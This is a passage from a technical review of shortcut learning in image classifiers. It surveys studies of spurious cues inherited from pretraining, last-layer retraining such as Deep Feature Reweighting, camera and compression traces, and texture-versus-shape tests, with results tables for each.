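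Salman and colleagues then tried to remove the cue by adding squares evenly across all the classes in the target dataset, so that the square no longer predicted the class. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the effect, but some of it remained when the backbone was frozen. A likely reason is that the last layer cannot recognise the target classes without some of the features that the square changes.

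Few real datasets contain yellow squares, so Salman and colleagues strengthened ordinary cues for the next two experiments. The first task was to tell cats from dogs in photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In the pretraining images, dogs appeared with people and cats did not. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on 485 cat and 485 dog photographs without people. The adapted network was still highly sensitive to people, whether or not the backbone was frozen.

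In the second experiment, the task was to classify celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset as old or young. The pretraining set had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. A control network was pretrained on 2,500 images from each group. Adapting the biased network to a target set of only women, half old and half young, left it more likely to classify a man as old. Adding men to the target set did not fix this, even when all four groups were equal in size. After full fine-tuning on that balanced set, the network was still more sensitive to gender than the control.

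The last experiments left the pretraining data unchanged. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to classify a picture as "tennis ball" when it contains a round yellow shape and as "chainlink fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. Salman and colleagues adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, none of them tennis balls or fences, and then added these patterns to the test images. The adapted models' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 spread their predictions almost evenly over the ten classes on the same altered images, so the shift was not simply due to the patterns spoiling the pictures. Cowboy hats had a similar effect, and the fence and tennis-ball patterns also affected models adapted to several other datasets, including one of bird species.

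| Cue from pretraining | Target training images | Frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | no squares | survives | survives, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | squares spread evenly over classes | survives in part | disappears |
| People with dogs | no people | survives | survives |
| Gender with age | women only, half old and half young | survives | survives |
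| Gender with age | all four groups equal | survives | survives |
| Tennis-ball and fence patterns | neither class present | survives | survives |

The experiments with squares, tennis balls and fences directly test whether a model relies on a cue. The CIFAR-10 result is the most relevant to ordinary practice because it uses standard, unaltered pretraining and target sets, though its test images are unnatural. The damage from an inherited response to chain-link fences would depend on how often fences appear in front of the things the model has to recognise.

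### When new data overwrites an inherited cue

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) agree in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that adapted models can inherit shortcuts, but they found that modest changes to the fine-tuning data removed much of the problem. They fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-50 in all their experiments.

They first pretrained one network to tell men from women and three control networks to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA images to recognise 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without an attribute whom the model wrongly labels as having it. The network pretrained on gender was more biased than all three controls for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the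 eyes), but not for the other seven.

Inheritance was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, when it was harder to learn than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning images. The second condition fits the theory of simplicity bias. Erasing the difference between starting points took around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags.

In the main experiment, Wang and Russakovsky kept the test set fixed and changed the mix of fine-tuning images. In the eyebags task, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags, so a model could gain accuracy by reporting eyebags more often in men. The table gives results for MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, after fine-tuning on 1,024 images with a larger share of women. A difference of −0.46 means the false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men.

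| Share of women among people with eyebags in the fine-tuning data | AUC | Difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as test set) | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

With the 30% mix, the difference fell by about two fifths and AUC did not drop. The 40% mix nearly removed the difference but lowered AUC by 0.03. The researchers had to find more images to change the mix, but they got part of the benefit by giving more weight to the rare images they already had. When they weighted the images to imitate the 40% mix, AUC was 0.86 and the difference was −0.17.

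The result also held in a less uniform dataset. When Wang and Russakovsky trained a network to recognise chairs in MS-COCO photographs, raising the share of women among the people pictured with chairs from 20% to 40% reduced the difference from −0.024 to −0.002, and AUC stayed at 0.84. They found a similar effect for objects whose appearance was mostly missing from the pretraining set, using 15 household objects from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes in many countries and at many income levels. An ImageNet network fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, had the correct object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time. A network pretrained on a more geographically varied collection scored 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20% lifted the ImageNet network to 21.7%, so changing about a dozen fine-tuning images improved accuracy more than changing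 the backbone did.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues got different results because they froze layers. That can only be part of the explanation, since the people, gender and ImageNet cues all survived full fine-tuning. The experiments also differ in whether the cue appears in the target images. Training on images of cats and dogs without people doesn't penalise a network for responding to people. In the eyebags experiment, every image shows a man or a woman, and each added woman with eyebags is an exception to the shortcut. Similarly, the yellow square cue survived full fine-tuning when the target images had no squares and disappeared when they had squares in every class.

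The balanced CelebA faces remain an exception, because the bias survived even though gender varied freely in the target images. This is possibly because the old and new tasks were the same. The network started with a working rule for age that already included gender, so fine-tuning may have done less to replace it. Salman and colleagues also ask a different question from Wang and Russakovsky. They ask whether any extra sensitivity remains compared with a clean starting point, while Wang and Russakovsky ask how far a developer can reduce the bias, and a bias can fall by nine tenths and still be larger than the control's.

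Overwriting is therefore a good remedy for a cue that the developer has identified and can vary in the new data, provided there are enough images and all layers can change. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data can also help, as Izmailov and colleagues showed on Waterbirds. Neither method addresses a cue that nobody has thought of. For example, few people preparing data for CIFAR-10 would think to add chain-link fences.

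The type of pretraining may also affect how much a model keeps. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, measured how similar a network's features were for pairs of image sets, such as pictures of men and pictures of cars. They ranked these similarities before and after fine-tuning and checked how well the two rankings agreed. Networks pretrained with labels on large datasets such as ImageNet-21k kept their original associations more than networks pretrained on images alone. This method measures what the features encode, so it doesn't show whether the adapted models' predictions depended on gender.

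### How full fine-tuning can damage good features

Full fine-tuning may weaken inherited cues more than keeping the backbone frozen does, but it can also damage features that would have helped under distribution shift. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) finds that full fine-tuning does better than a linear probe on a frozen backbone when test images come from the training source, but can do worse when the shift is large.

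The explanation uses the same fact as the derivation by Salman and colleagues, that training changes a network only in the directions its training images cover. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each image contains two useful cues with values x₁ and x₂, and the correct score is x₁ + x₂. The backbone computes one feature,

f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂,

and pretraining has already set both b₁ and b₂ to the ideal value of 1. The developer adds a last layer with a single weight w, which starts at 0. In all of the developer's training images, x₂ happens to be 0.

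A linear probe keeps the backbone fixed and raises w to 1. The score is then correct for every image, including later images where x₂ is not 0.

Full fine-tuning changes w and b₁ together, but it cannot change b₂, because x₂ is always 0 in training. If the training steps are very small, w² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, and training stops when w·b₁ reaches 1, at w ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The model then fits every training image perfectly, and would also fit held-out images from the same source perfectly. But if x₂ varies in use, the model multiplies it by w·b₂ ≈ 0.79 instead of the correct 1, because fine-tuning increased b₁ to suit the new last layer and left b₂ unchanged.

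The damage comes from starting with an untrained last layer, so the study's remedy is to train that layer first, with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, w would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, so there would be no error left to correct and b₁ would stay at 1. In the study's experiments, this two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning both on images from the training source and on shifted ones.

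This result limits the advice of Raghu and colleagues, who suggested that developers should always prefer fine-tuning to a frozen backbone after finding that fine-tuning on only 5,000 retinal photographs gave a higher AUC. They compared the two methods on images from the same source as the training set, where fine-tuning has the advantage. A developer who chose between them by in-distribution accuracy alone could pick the one that does worse at a new clinic.

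Freezing the backbone is safer only if the pretrained features are good for the task, because it preserves an unwanted response to yellow squares just as well as a useful feature.

### Camera and compression traces

All the cues so far are visible to a person, but backbones also retain traces of how an image was taken and stored. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 frozen backbones for processing traces, which come from steps such as JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing, and for acquisition traces, which come from the camera and its settings.

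The researchers first used linear probes to test whether the backbones encode these traces. They compressed each ImageNet photograph in one of six ways, and probes on some backbones identified the compression method more than 80% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. To test for camera traces, they collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and covered the central 90% of each so that a probe could not rely on the picture's subject. Probes on most caption-trained backbones could still distinguish smartphone pictures from others more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

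They then tested whether the traces affect recognition, using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label most common among the training images with the most similar features. For each test image, they prepared two versions of the training images. In one, images of the correct class had the same JPEG compression as the test image, and all other images had a different compression. In the other, they reversed this. The pictures show the same things in both versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the compression.

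For some backbones the difference was large. In one example from such a backbone, four of the ten most similar images belonged to the right class when all the images had the same compression. This rose to eight when compression favoured the right class and fell to two when it favoured wrong ones. A more common robustness test, which compresses all training images one way and all test images another, lowered accuracy only slightly. That test does not reveal the problem because compression is the same for every class and so cannot favour a wrong one.

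The camera had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each backbone was given one picture and had to find its partner among many others. Backbones did well when the other pictures came from a different type of camera than the given picture. When they came from the same type, the share of correct matches for some backbones fell from nearly 100% to below 85%.

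Caption-trained backbones such as CLIP were the most sensitive, and those pretrained on images alone were the least. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training methods explain much of this difference. Image-only methods usually blur, recolour and crop the training pictures heavily, which removes many low-level traces, while caption-based methods mostly do not. When the researchers trained a caption-based model on pictures altered in these ways, its features contained less information about processing and cameras.

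Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) propose in *Invisible Shortcuts* that backbones learn these traces as shortcuts because people photograph and process different subjects in different ways. Football pictures, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They measured such links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 when two properties are unrelated to 1 when one fully determines the other. For JPEG settings and class labels, it was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Both values are low, but backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to the traces. The two datasets also differ in size and content, so this comparison alone is weak evidence for this explanation.

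Stojnić and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one of them to each ImageNet class. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, which makes Cramér's V roughly equal to p. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of several values of p.

As p rose, the networks encoded compression more clearly and their answers depended on it more. They also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, which the researchers had not manipulated. Accuracy on the original ImageNet test images fell when the correlation was strong, but accuracy on test images with the same link between class and compression as the training set rose with p. An evaluation on images from the training source would therefore have ranked the networks in the wrong order,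 with those that relied most on the shortcut at the top.

For caption-based training, the researchers used LAION, a very large collection of images and captions from the web. They took the roughly 40 million images that still had camera data and sorted their captions into 6,238 topics. They then built three subsets of 6.4 million images each, varying how strongly topic was linked to camera settings, and trained a CLIP-style ResNet-50 on each subset.

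| LAION subset | Cramér's V between topic and camera settings | Effect of traces on recognition | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker link | 0.166 | tended to be lowest | highest |
| Ordinary sample | 0.255 | between the two | between the two |
| Stronger link | 0.396 | highest | lowest |

Linear probes for the camera settings gave a less clear pattern across the three subsets, so a developer who trained only probes might have missed the effect on recognition.

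Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies. The first randomly blurs images, alters their colours and turns some grey during pretraining. The second adds one linear layer after a finished backbone. A probe learns to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output, and then the layer learns to make the probe's predictions as uninformative as possible while keeping its output close to the original features. The researchers repeat these two steps ten times. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The three columns on the right show the change in performance, in percentage points, when the trace favours the right answer or a wrong one.

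| Remedy | Accuracy | JPEG | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Both remedies reduced sensitivity to all three traces, although the added layer had learned only from JPEG settings. Each lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point. Altering the training images also raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on a test set of artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on one of sketches. Choosing by ordinary accuracy would again have selected the less robust network. Among released backbones, the added layer often helped very sensitive ones, such as those trained on captions, when the images were shifted. It sometimes hurt less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2.

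The traces are sometimes relevant to the task. In a further test, the networks trained with strong links between compression and class were better than the ordinary one at telling computer-generated images from photographs. The traces are part of the core cue for that task, so removing them could do harm. Stojnić and colleagues do not settle how strongly the traces affect tasks built on such backbones.

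## Last-layer experiments: what the backbone encodes and what the classifier uses

A model may fail on conflict images because the backbone's features are poor or because the last layer weights them badly. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two problems, which need different fixes. Training a new last layer takes only minutes, but it helps only if the features are good.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

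Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method that locates the fault. They call it Deep Feature Reweighting, and it has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole network in the ordinary way, on training images that contain the spurious cue.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the backbone exactly as it is.
3. Collect a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from every group, so that the spurious cue no longer predicts the label.
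4. Train a new last layer on the backbone's features for these images, and compare worst-group accuracy before and after.

The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a set balanced across all four groups has 532. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, and a classifier trained on that many features can easily overfit 532 images. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They also trained the last layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

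They ran the same test on CelebA, where the task was to classify people as blond or non-blond. Gender is the spurious cue, and blond men make up 1% of the training images.

| Task | Last layer | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | original | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Waterbirds | retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour | original | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| CelebA hair colour | retrained | 88.3% | 91.3% |

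Group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% and 88.9% on the same two tasks, but it trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training image.

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training set, where the background and gender are useful evidence. On Waterbirds, the original average of 98.1% implies at least 62% accuracy on conflict images, while the retrained average of 94.2% implies no minimum because a model using only the background would score 95%. Yet the retrained model classifies at least 92.9% of every group correctly. A developer who chose between the two last layers by in-distribution accuracy would wrongly pick the original.

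Because only the last layer changes, the comparison separates what the backbone encodes from what the classifier uses. Accuracy after retraining shows how well a linear classifier can identify the type of bird from the backbone's features. Accuracy before retraining also depends on how the original last layer weighted those features. On Waterbirds, this weighting accounts for an 18-point gap between the two accuracies.

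Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the original models, without retraining them, on test images whose backgrounds had been replaced with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a model trained on the usual 95% mix, and from 38.4% to 94.0% for a model trained without any conflict images. A model trained on evenly mixed backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey images, only slightly more than the other two.

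These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may already have been able to recognize birds. To check whether ordinary training can teach a neglected cue, the researchers trained small networks from random weights on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit predicted the label in every training image, the networks' accuracy on their worst group was 0%. A new last layer could still identify the harder picture well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit was wrong in just 1% of training images, a new last layer came close to the best possible accuracy for all three kinds of picture. So networks that rely only on the simplest cue, as Shah and colleagues found, may still learn about the others.

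### How much of this comes from pretraining

On Waterbirds, the pretrained backbone contains most of the useful information before the developer trains anything. Izmailov and colleagues trained a new last layer on balanced held-out images for two kinds of backbone: those straight from pretraining and those that had also been fine-tuned on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. The table gives worst-group accuracy for each.

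| Backbone | Never trained on Waterbirds | Fine-tuned on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-1k | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The larger ImageNet collection includes many of the bird types in Waterbirds as classes, so the second row is expected. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a main test of what a network learns from its training images. Fine-tuning mattered more on their other tasks. On CelebA, for example, an untrained backbone reached 88.3%, and the best fine-tuned one reached 92.2%.

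This also changes how to interpret the rise from 68.8% to 91.1% that Izmailov and colleagues got by retraining the last layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50. The features were good, but ordinary training on the biased images contributed only a little to their quality.

The same experiment shows that group DRO's advantage over ordinary training came largely from a better last layer, and that its features were no better. Group DRO with early stopping scored 90.6% in the worst group, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of both models, the two were almost level, at 90% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training.

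To compare kinds of pretraining, they trained a ResNet-50 from five starting points: random weights, supervised ImageNet pretraining, and three methods that learn from ImageNet images without labels (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). They then retrained each model's last layer. The model that started from random weights did much worse than the others on Waterbirds and a satellite-image task, and somewhat worse on CelebA. Supervised pretraining gave the best features overall, but the label-free methods were nearly as good.

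The features also encode the spurious cue. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a last layer to classify the background instead of the bird, its worst-group accuracy was about 91%. A retrained Waterbirds model therefore makes little use of a cue that its backbone encodes about as clearly as the bird.

### When high accuracy is a sign of good features

Izmailov and colleagues examined how a model's in-distribution accuracy relates to the quality of its features. They trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on the satellite images and 40 on chest X-rays, with varied architectures and pretraining. For each model, they compared average accuracy with worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer. The relation was nearly linear on every task except the X-rays. The most accurate models also had the features from which a new last layer could best recover the core cue, and convolutional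 networks and vision transformers followed the same pattern.

This is the strongest argument for treating high accuracy as evidence about cues, but it applies only to what the backbone encodes. A model that keeps its original last layer still relies on the background as much as before, however good its features are. Izmailov and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that spurious correlations do not matter.

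Before retraining, the relation was less regular. Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that, for many distribution shifts, accuracy on the shifted images rises roughly linearly with in-distribution accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If this held for shortcuts, a developer could choose the most accurate model. It held for the satellite images and roughly for the X-rays. But on Waterbirds, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, largely regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 that averaged 95.45% had the highest worst-group accuracy, ahead of a ConvNeXt that averaged 96.2%.

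Even with a good ranking, none of those 78 CelebA models would have been safe to use. The ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy, at only 51%, so every model was wrong on about half or more of the images in some group.

The networks that Stojnić and colleagues trained on recompressed ImageNet pictures are a clearer exception, because accuracy on images from the training source ranked them in the wrong order. The results probably differ because Stojnić and colleagues varied only how useful the shortcut was, so the extra accuracy came from the shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues varied design and pretraining, and a better network can recognise both birds and backgrounds more accurately.

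Larger backbones do not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image and text networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters and measured worst-group accuracy without retraining the last layer, so their results describe the whole model. When they balanced the classes in a suitable way, larger networks generally did better, by up to 12 points among networks large enough to fit every training example. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger networks did no better and sometimes did worse.

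Class balancing means training on equal numbers of examples from each class. It requires no knowledge of the spurious cue, but the right method depends on whether the rare group is in the larger or smaller class. Waterbirds has about 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. Discarding landbirds until the classes are equal would leave about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell when LaBonte and colleagues did this. The same method worked well on CelebA because the rare blond men are in the smaller class, so none are discarded. Showing blond images more often instead of discarding others failed on CelebA after long training, which LaBonte and colleagues attribute to the network overfitting the repeated images of the few blond men.

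None of these comparisons includes DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. The models that Izmailov and colleagues tested date from 2022 or earlier, and LaBonte and colleagues used ResNet, ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin networks. The trend suggests that newer backbones would have good features for birds and hair colour, but extrapolating from older models gives only weak evidence about a radiology task or a backbone trained differently.

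### When the labels are noisier than the shortcut

Retraining the last layer works only if the backbone has kept the core cue, and ordinary training can weaken that cue. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) shows that whether this happens depends on two kinds of noise. Core noise is how often the label disagrees with the core cue, as when an expert mislabels a bird. Spurious noise is how often the label disagrees with the spurious cue.

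They analyse a network with two linear layers that predicts a number from a core cue c and a spurious cue s. The training error is lowest when the network gives the core cue a weight of α and the spurious cue a weight of 1 − α, with

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²),

where η_c and η_s are the sizes of the core and spurious noise. The network uses each cue less the noisier it is.

Now suppose that the backbone has room for only one feature, f = αc + (1 − α)s, and that the spurious cue then stops predicting the label. A new last layer can only rescale f. If the spurious cue is twice as noisy as the core cue, α is 0.8. Multiplying f by 1.25 restores the core cue to its full weight of 1 and leaves the spurious cue with a weight of 0.25. If the core cue is twice as noisy as the spurious cue, α is 0.2. Restoring the core cue then requires multiplying f by 5, which gives the spurious cue a weight of 4.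 A smaller multiplier would reduce that weight but leave the core cue too weak.

Ye and colleagues prove two results for backbones with more features. If the core noise η_c is smaller than the spurious noise η_s, then after long enough training, the error with a new last layer is at most about 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the smallest possible error. If the core noise is larger, the error can be far above that minimum.

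Waterbirds is an easy case by this standard. Apart from some mislabelled species, its labels always match the bird, while the background is misleading 5% of the time. To make the task harder, Ye and colleagues flipped some labels in both the training and retraining images but kept the test labels correct. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training a new last layer.

| Labels flipped | Pretrained backbone, no fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Freeze then Train |
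|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

Fine-tuning on Waterbirds made the backbone's features worse once the labels were noisier than the background. This happened because the background then predicted the labels more reliably than the birds did, although full fine-tuning can also distort pretrained features for other reasons.

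Their remedy, Freeze then Train, preserves part of what the backbone learned in pretraining. It compresses the pretrained features without using labels, freezes the result as a quarter of the final features, and trains a second copy of the backbone to supply the rest. The method scored half a point lower when the labels were clean and almost five points higher when 10% of them were wrong.

In medical images, a treatment device may often predict the recorded diagnosis better than the visible signs of disease do, because experts disagree about faint signs, while a device is either in the picture or not. When it does, ordinary training will favour the device, and the model may have high in-distribution accuracy but poor features for the disease.

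### Where in the network the shortcut forms

The Waterbirds results suggest that a shortcut lies mainly in the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this by combining network parts trained on different data. They divided each network into six blocks, with the last layer as the sixth. Some blocks trained on clean images, in which the spurious cue did not predict the label, and others on skewed images, in which it almost always did. The blocks trained together, so each could adapt to the others as in ordinary training.

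The table shows error rates for a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights, measured on clean test images from a version of Waterbirds. The two figures for mixed networks are calculated from the shares of the extra error that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| First five blocks trained on | Last layer trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| clean images | clean images | 2.1% |
| skewed images | skewed images | 18.2% |
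| skewed images | clean images | about 7% |
| clean images | skewed images | about 2% |

The network with skewed blocks and a clean last layer resembles one produced by Deep Feature Reweighting. The clean last layer removed about two thirds of the extra error. The rest remained because the earlier blocks had lost some of the information about the birds. Across four network designs and three datasets, a clean last layer removed 67% to 88% of the extra error when the skew was strong.

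In the opposite combination, where the earlier blocks had learned from clean images and the last layer was trained on skewed ones, the last layer hardly used the shortcut. The earlier blocks must first make the background easy to use, so although the last layer is a good place to repair the model, the shortcut doesn't arise there alone. On the hair-colour task, the last layer by itself contributed at most about a sixth of the extra error, depending on the network.

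Tsoy and Konstantinov found no single block that accounted for a shortcut. Networks encoded a small digit stamped in the corner of an image in fairly early blocks, and gender in later ones. Remedies that freeze some layers or slow their training would therefore have to suit the dataset and network, and a developer who doesn't know the cue has little basis for choosing which layers to target.

### What a balanced set can miss

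Deep Feature Reweighting needs images from every group, but some groups may have none. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) uses a skin-lesion archive in which almost half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, have a coloured patch on the skin beside them. The researchers filled the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images, 60 for retraining and 479 for testing.

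| Group | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted on | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% in the worst group, which they define as the group where the original model did worst. After retraining, the lowest accuracy was 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch. Retraining improved the model but nearly quadrupled its false alarms on those lesions.

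Balancing the groups may have replaced one shortcut with another, which would make the accuracy in the last row too high. Before retraining, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions. Afterwards, accuracy was 13 points higher with a patch than without one. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones and to treat the pasted ones as a sign of cancer. The researchers did not test this explanation.

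Le and colleagues looked for features that retraining the last layer could not fix. Some features responded only to patches and some only to lesions. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone but switched to the patch when one was present. Retraining set 96% of the weights to zero, which removes features that respond only to patches, but a last layer cannot separate the two cues when one feature mixes them. Le and colleagues identified these features from maps of where each one was active, which they acknowledge may not be accurate enough.

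Chest X-rays raise a similar difficulty. In the dataset Izmailov and colleagues used, most patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain to treat it, and the researchers knew of no healthy patient with one. They could not build a balanced set, so they retrained the last layer on all the validation images. The lower of the two AUC scores, one for patients with a drain and one for patients without, rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%. If the data include no healthy patients with drains, retraining does not penalize the last layer for relying on the drain.

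Developers in such fields usually also have few images and no group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods, including Deep Feature Reweighting and group DRO, under these conditions. It used small datasets with very strong spurious correlations and left the same correlation in the validation images. Earlier studies often tuned their methods on validation sets with many conflict images, as in Waterbirds.

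Methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than the others. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It adds altered copies of training images to break the link between cue and label. Bender helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

It was also the only one of the five that did not need group labels. For the other four, Delzer and Bender tried both the true labels and labels from an automatic tool that sorts images by how the model appears to reach its decisions. The tool had trouble with complex cues and very small groups, the cases where a developer would need it most.

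They also found that with so few conflict images, validation results were unreliable for choosing a model or its settings. If the smallest group has ten validation images, one image changes the group's accuracy by ten percentage points. A developer could then easily choose a last layer that still relies on the shortcut over one that doesn't.

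## Altered test images: measuring which cue changes the prediction

A developer whose validation set contains only ten conflict images can make more by editing the ordinary ones. Counting how many predictions change after an edit directly measures how much the model relies on the edited cue. But few edits change only one cue, and published tests disagree partly because of these additional changes.

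### Counting changed predictions

Most studies report how far accuracy falls between the original and the altered images. This figure can hide many changes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, compare a model's two answers for each image. Some answers go from right to wrong (a share h of all images), some from wrong to right (r), and some from one wrong answer to another (w). Then

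fall in accuracy = h − r,

share of changed predictions = h + r + w.

Suppose a model classifies birds into 200 species, and a researcher replaces the background of every test image. If 12% of the predictions go from right to wrong, 9% from wrong to right and 4% from one wrong species to another, accuracy falls by only 3 points, although the edit changed 25% of the predictions. Wei and colleagues apply this arithmetic to blur, noise and re-photographed pictures, but it holds for any edit. When a study reports only the fall in accuracy on edited copies of the same images, the edit changed at least that share of the predictions.

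### Texture against shape

The best-known test of this kind uses images in which shape and texture indicate different objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 such cue-conflict images in 16 categories to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. All four networks had classified the source pictures correctly. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

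| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The training images explain much of this preference. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Its predictions then matched the shape 81% of the time.

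A network can score fairly high on ImageNet without learning objects' outlines or how their parts fit together. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the test images. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for the full network.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the test itself produced much of the apparent texture bias in convolutional networks, which researchers had widely accepted for several years. Style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape does. The texture also contains pieces of shape. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used pictures of many copies of the object,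 such as rows of bottles. Participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid breaks up the object's parts as well. A bilateral filter smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 16 categories. The first column of the table gives accuracy on intact images, and the others give the share of it that remained after each change.

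| | Intact images | Outline broken | Parts broken | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 93.6% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

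Breaking up the parts lowered accuracy by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The basic ResNet-50 was the most accurate network on intact images and one of the least accurate once the parts were shuffled. The researchers had chosen most of the images because an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the basic ResNet-50's lead on intact images means little.

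### Why the two tests disagree

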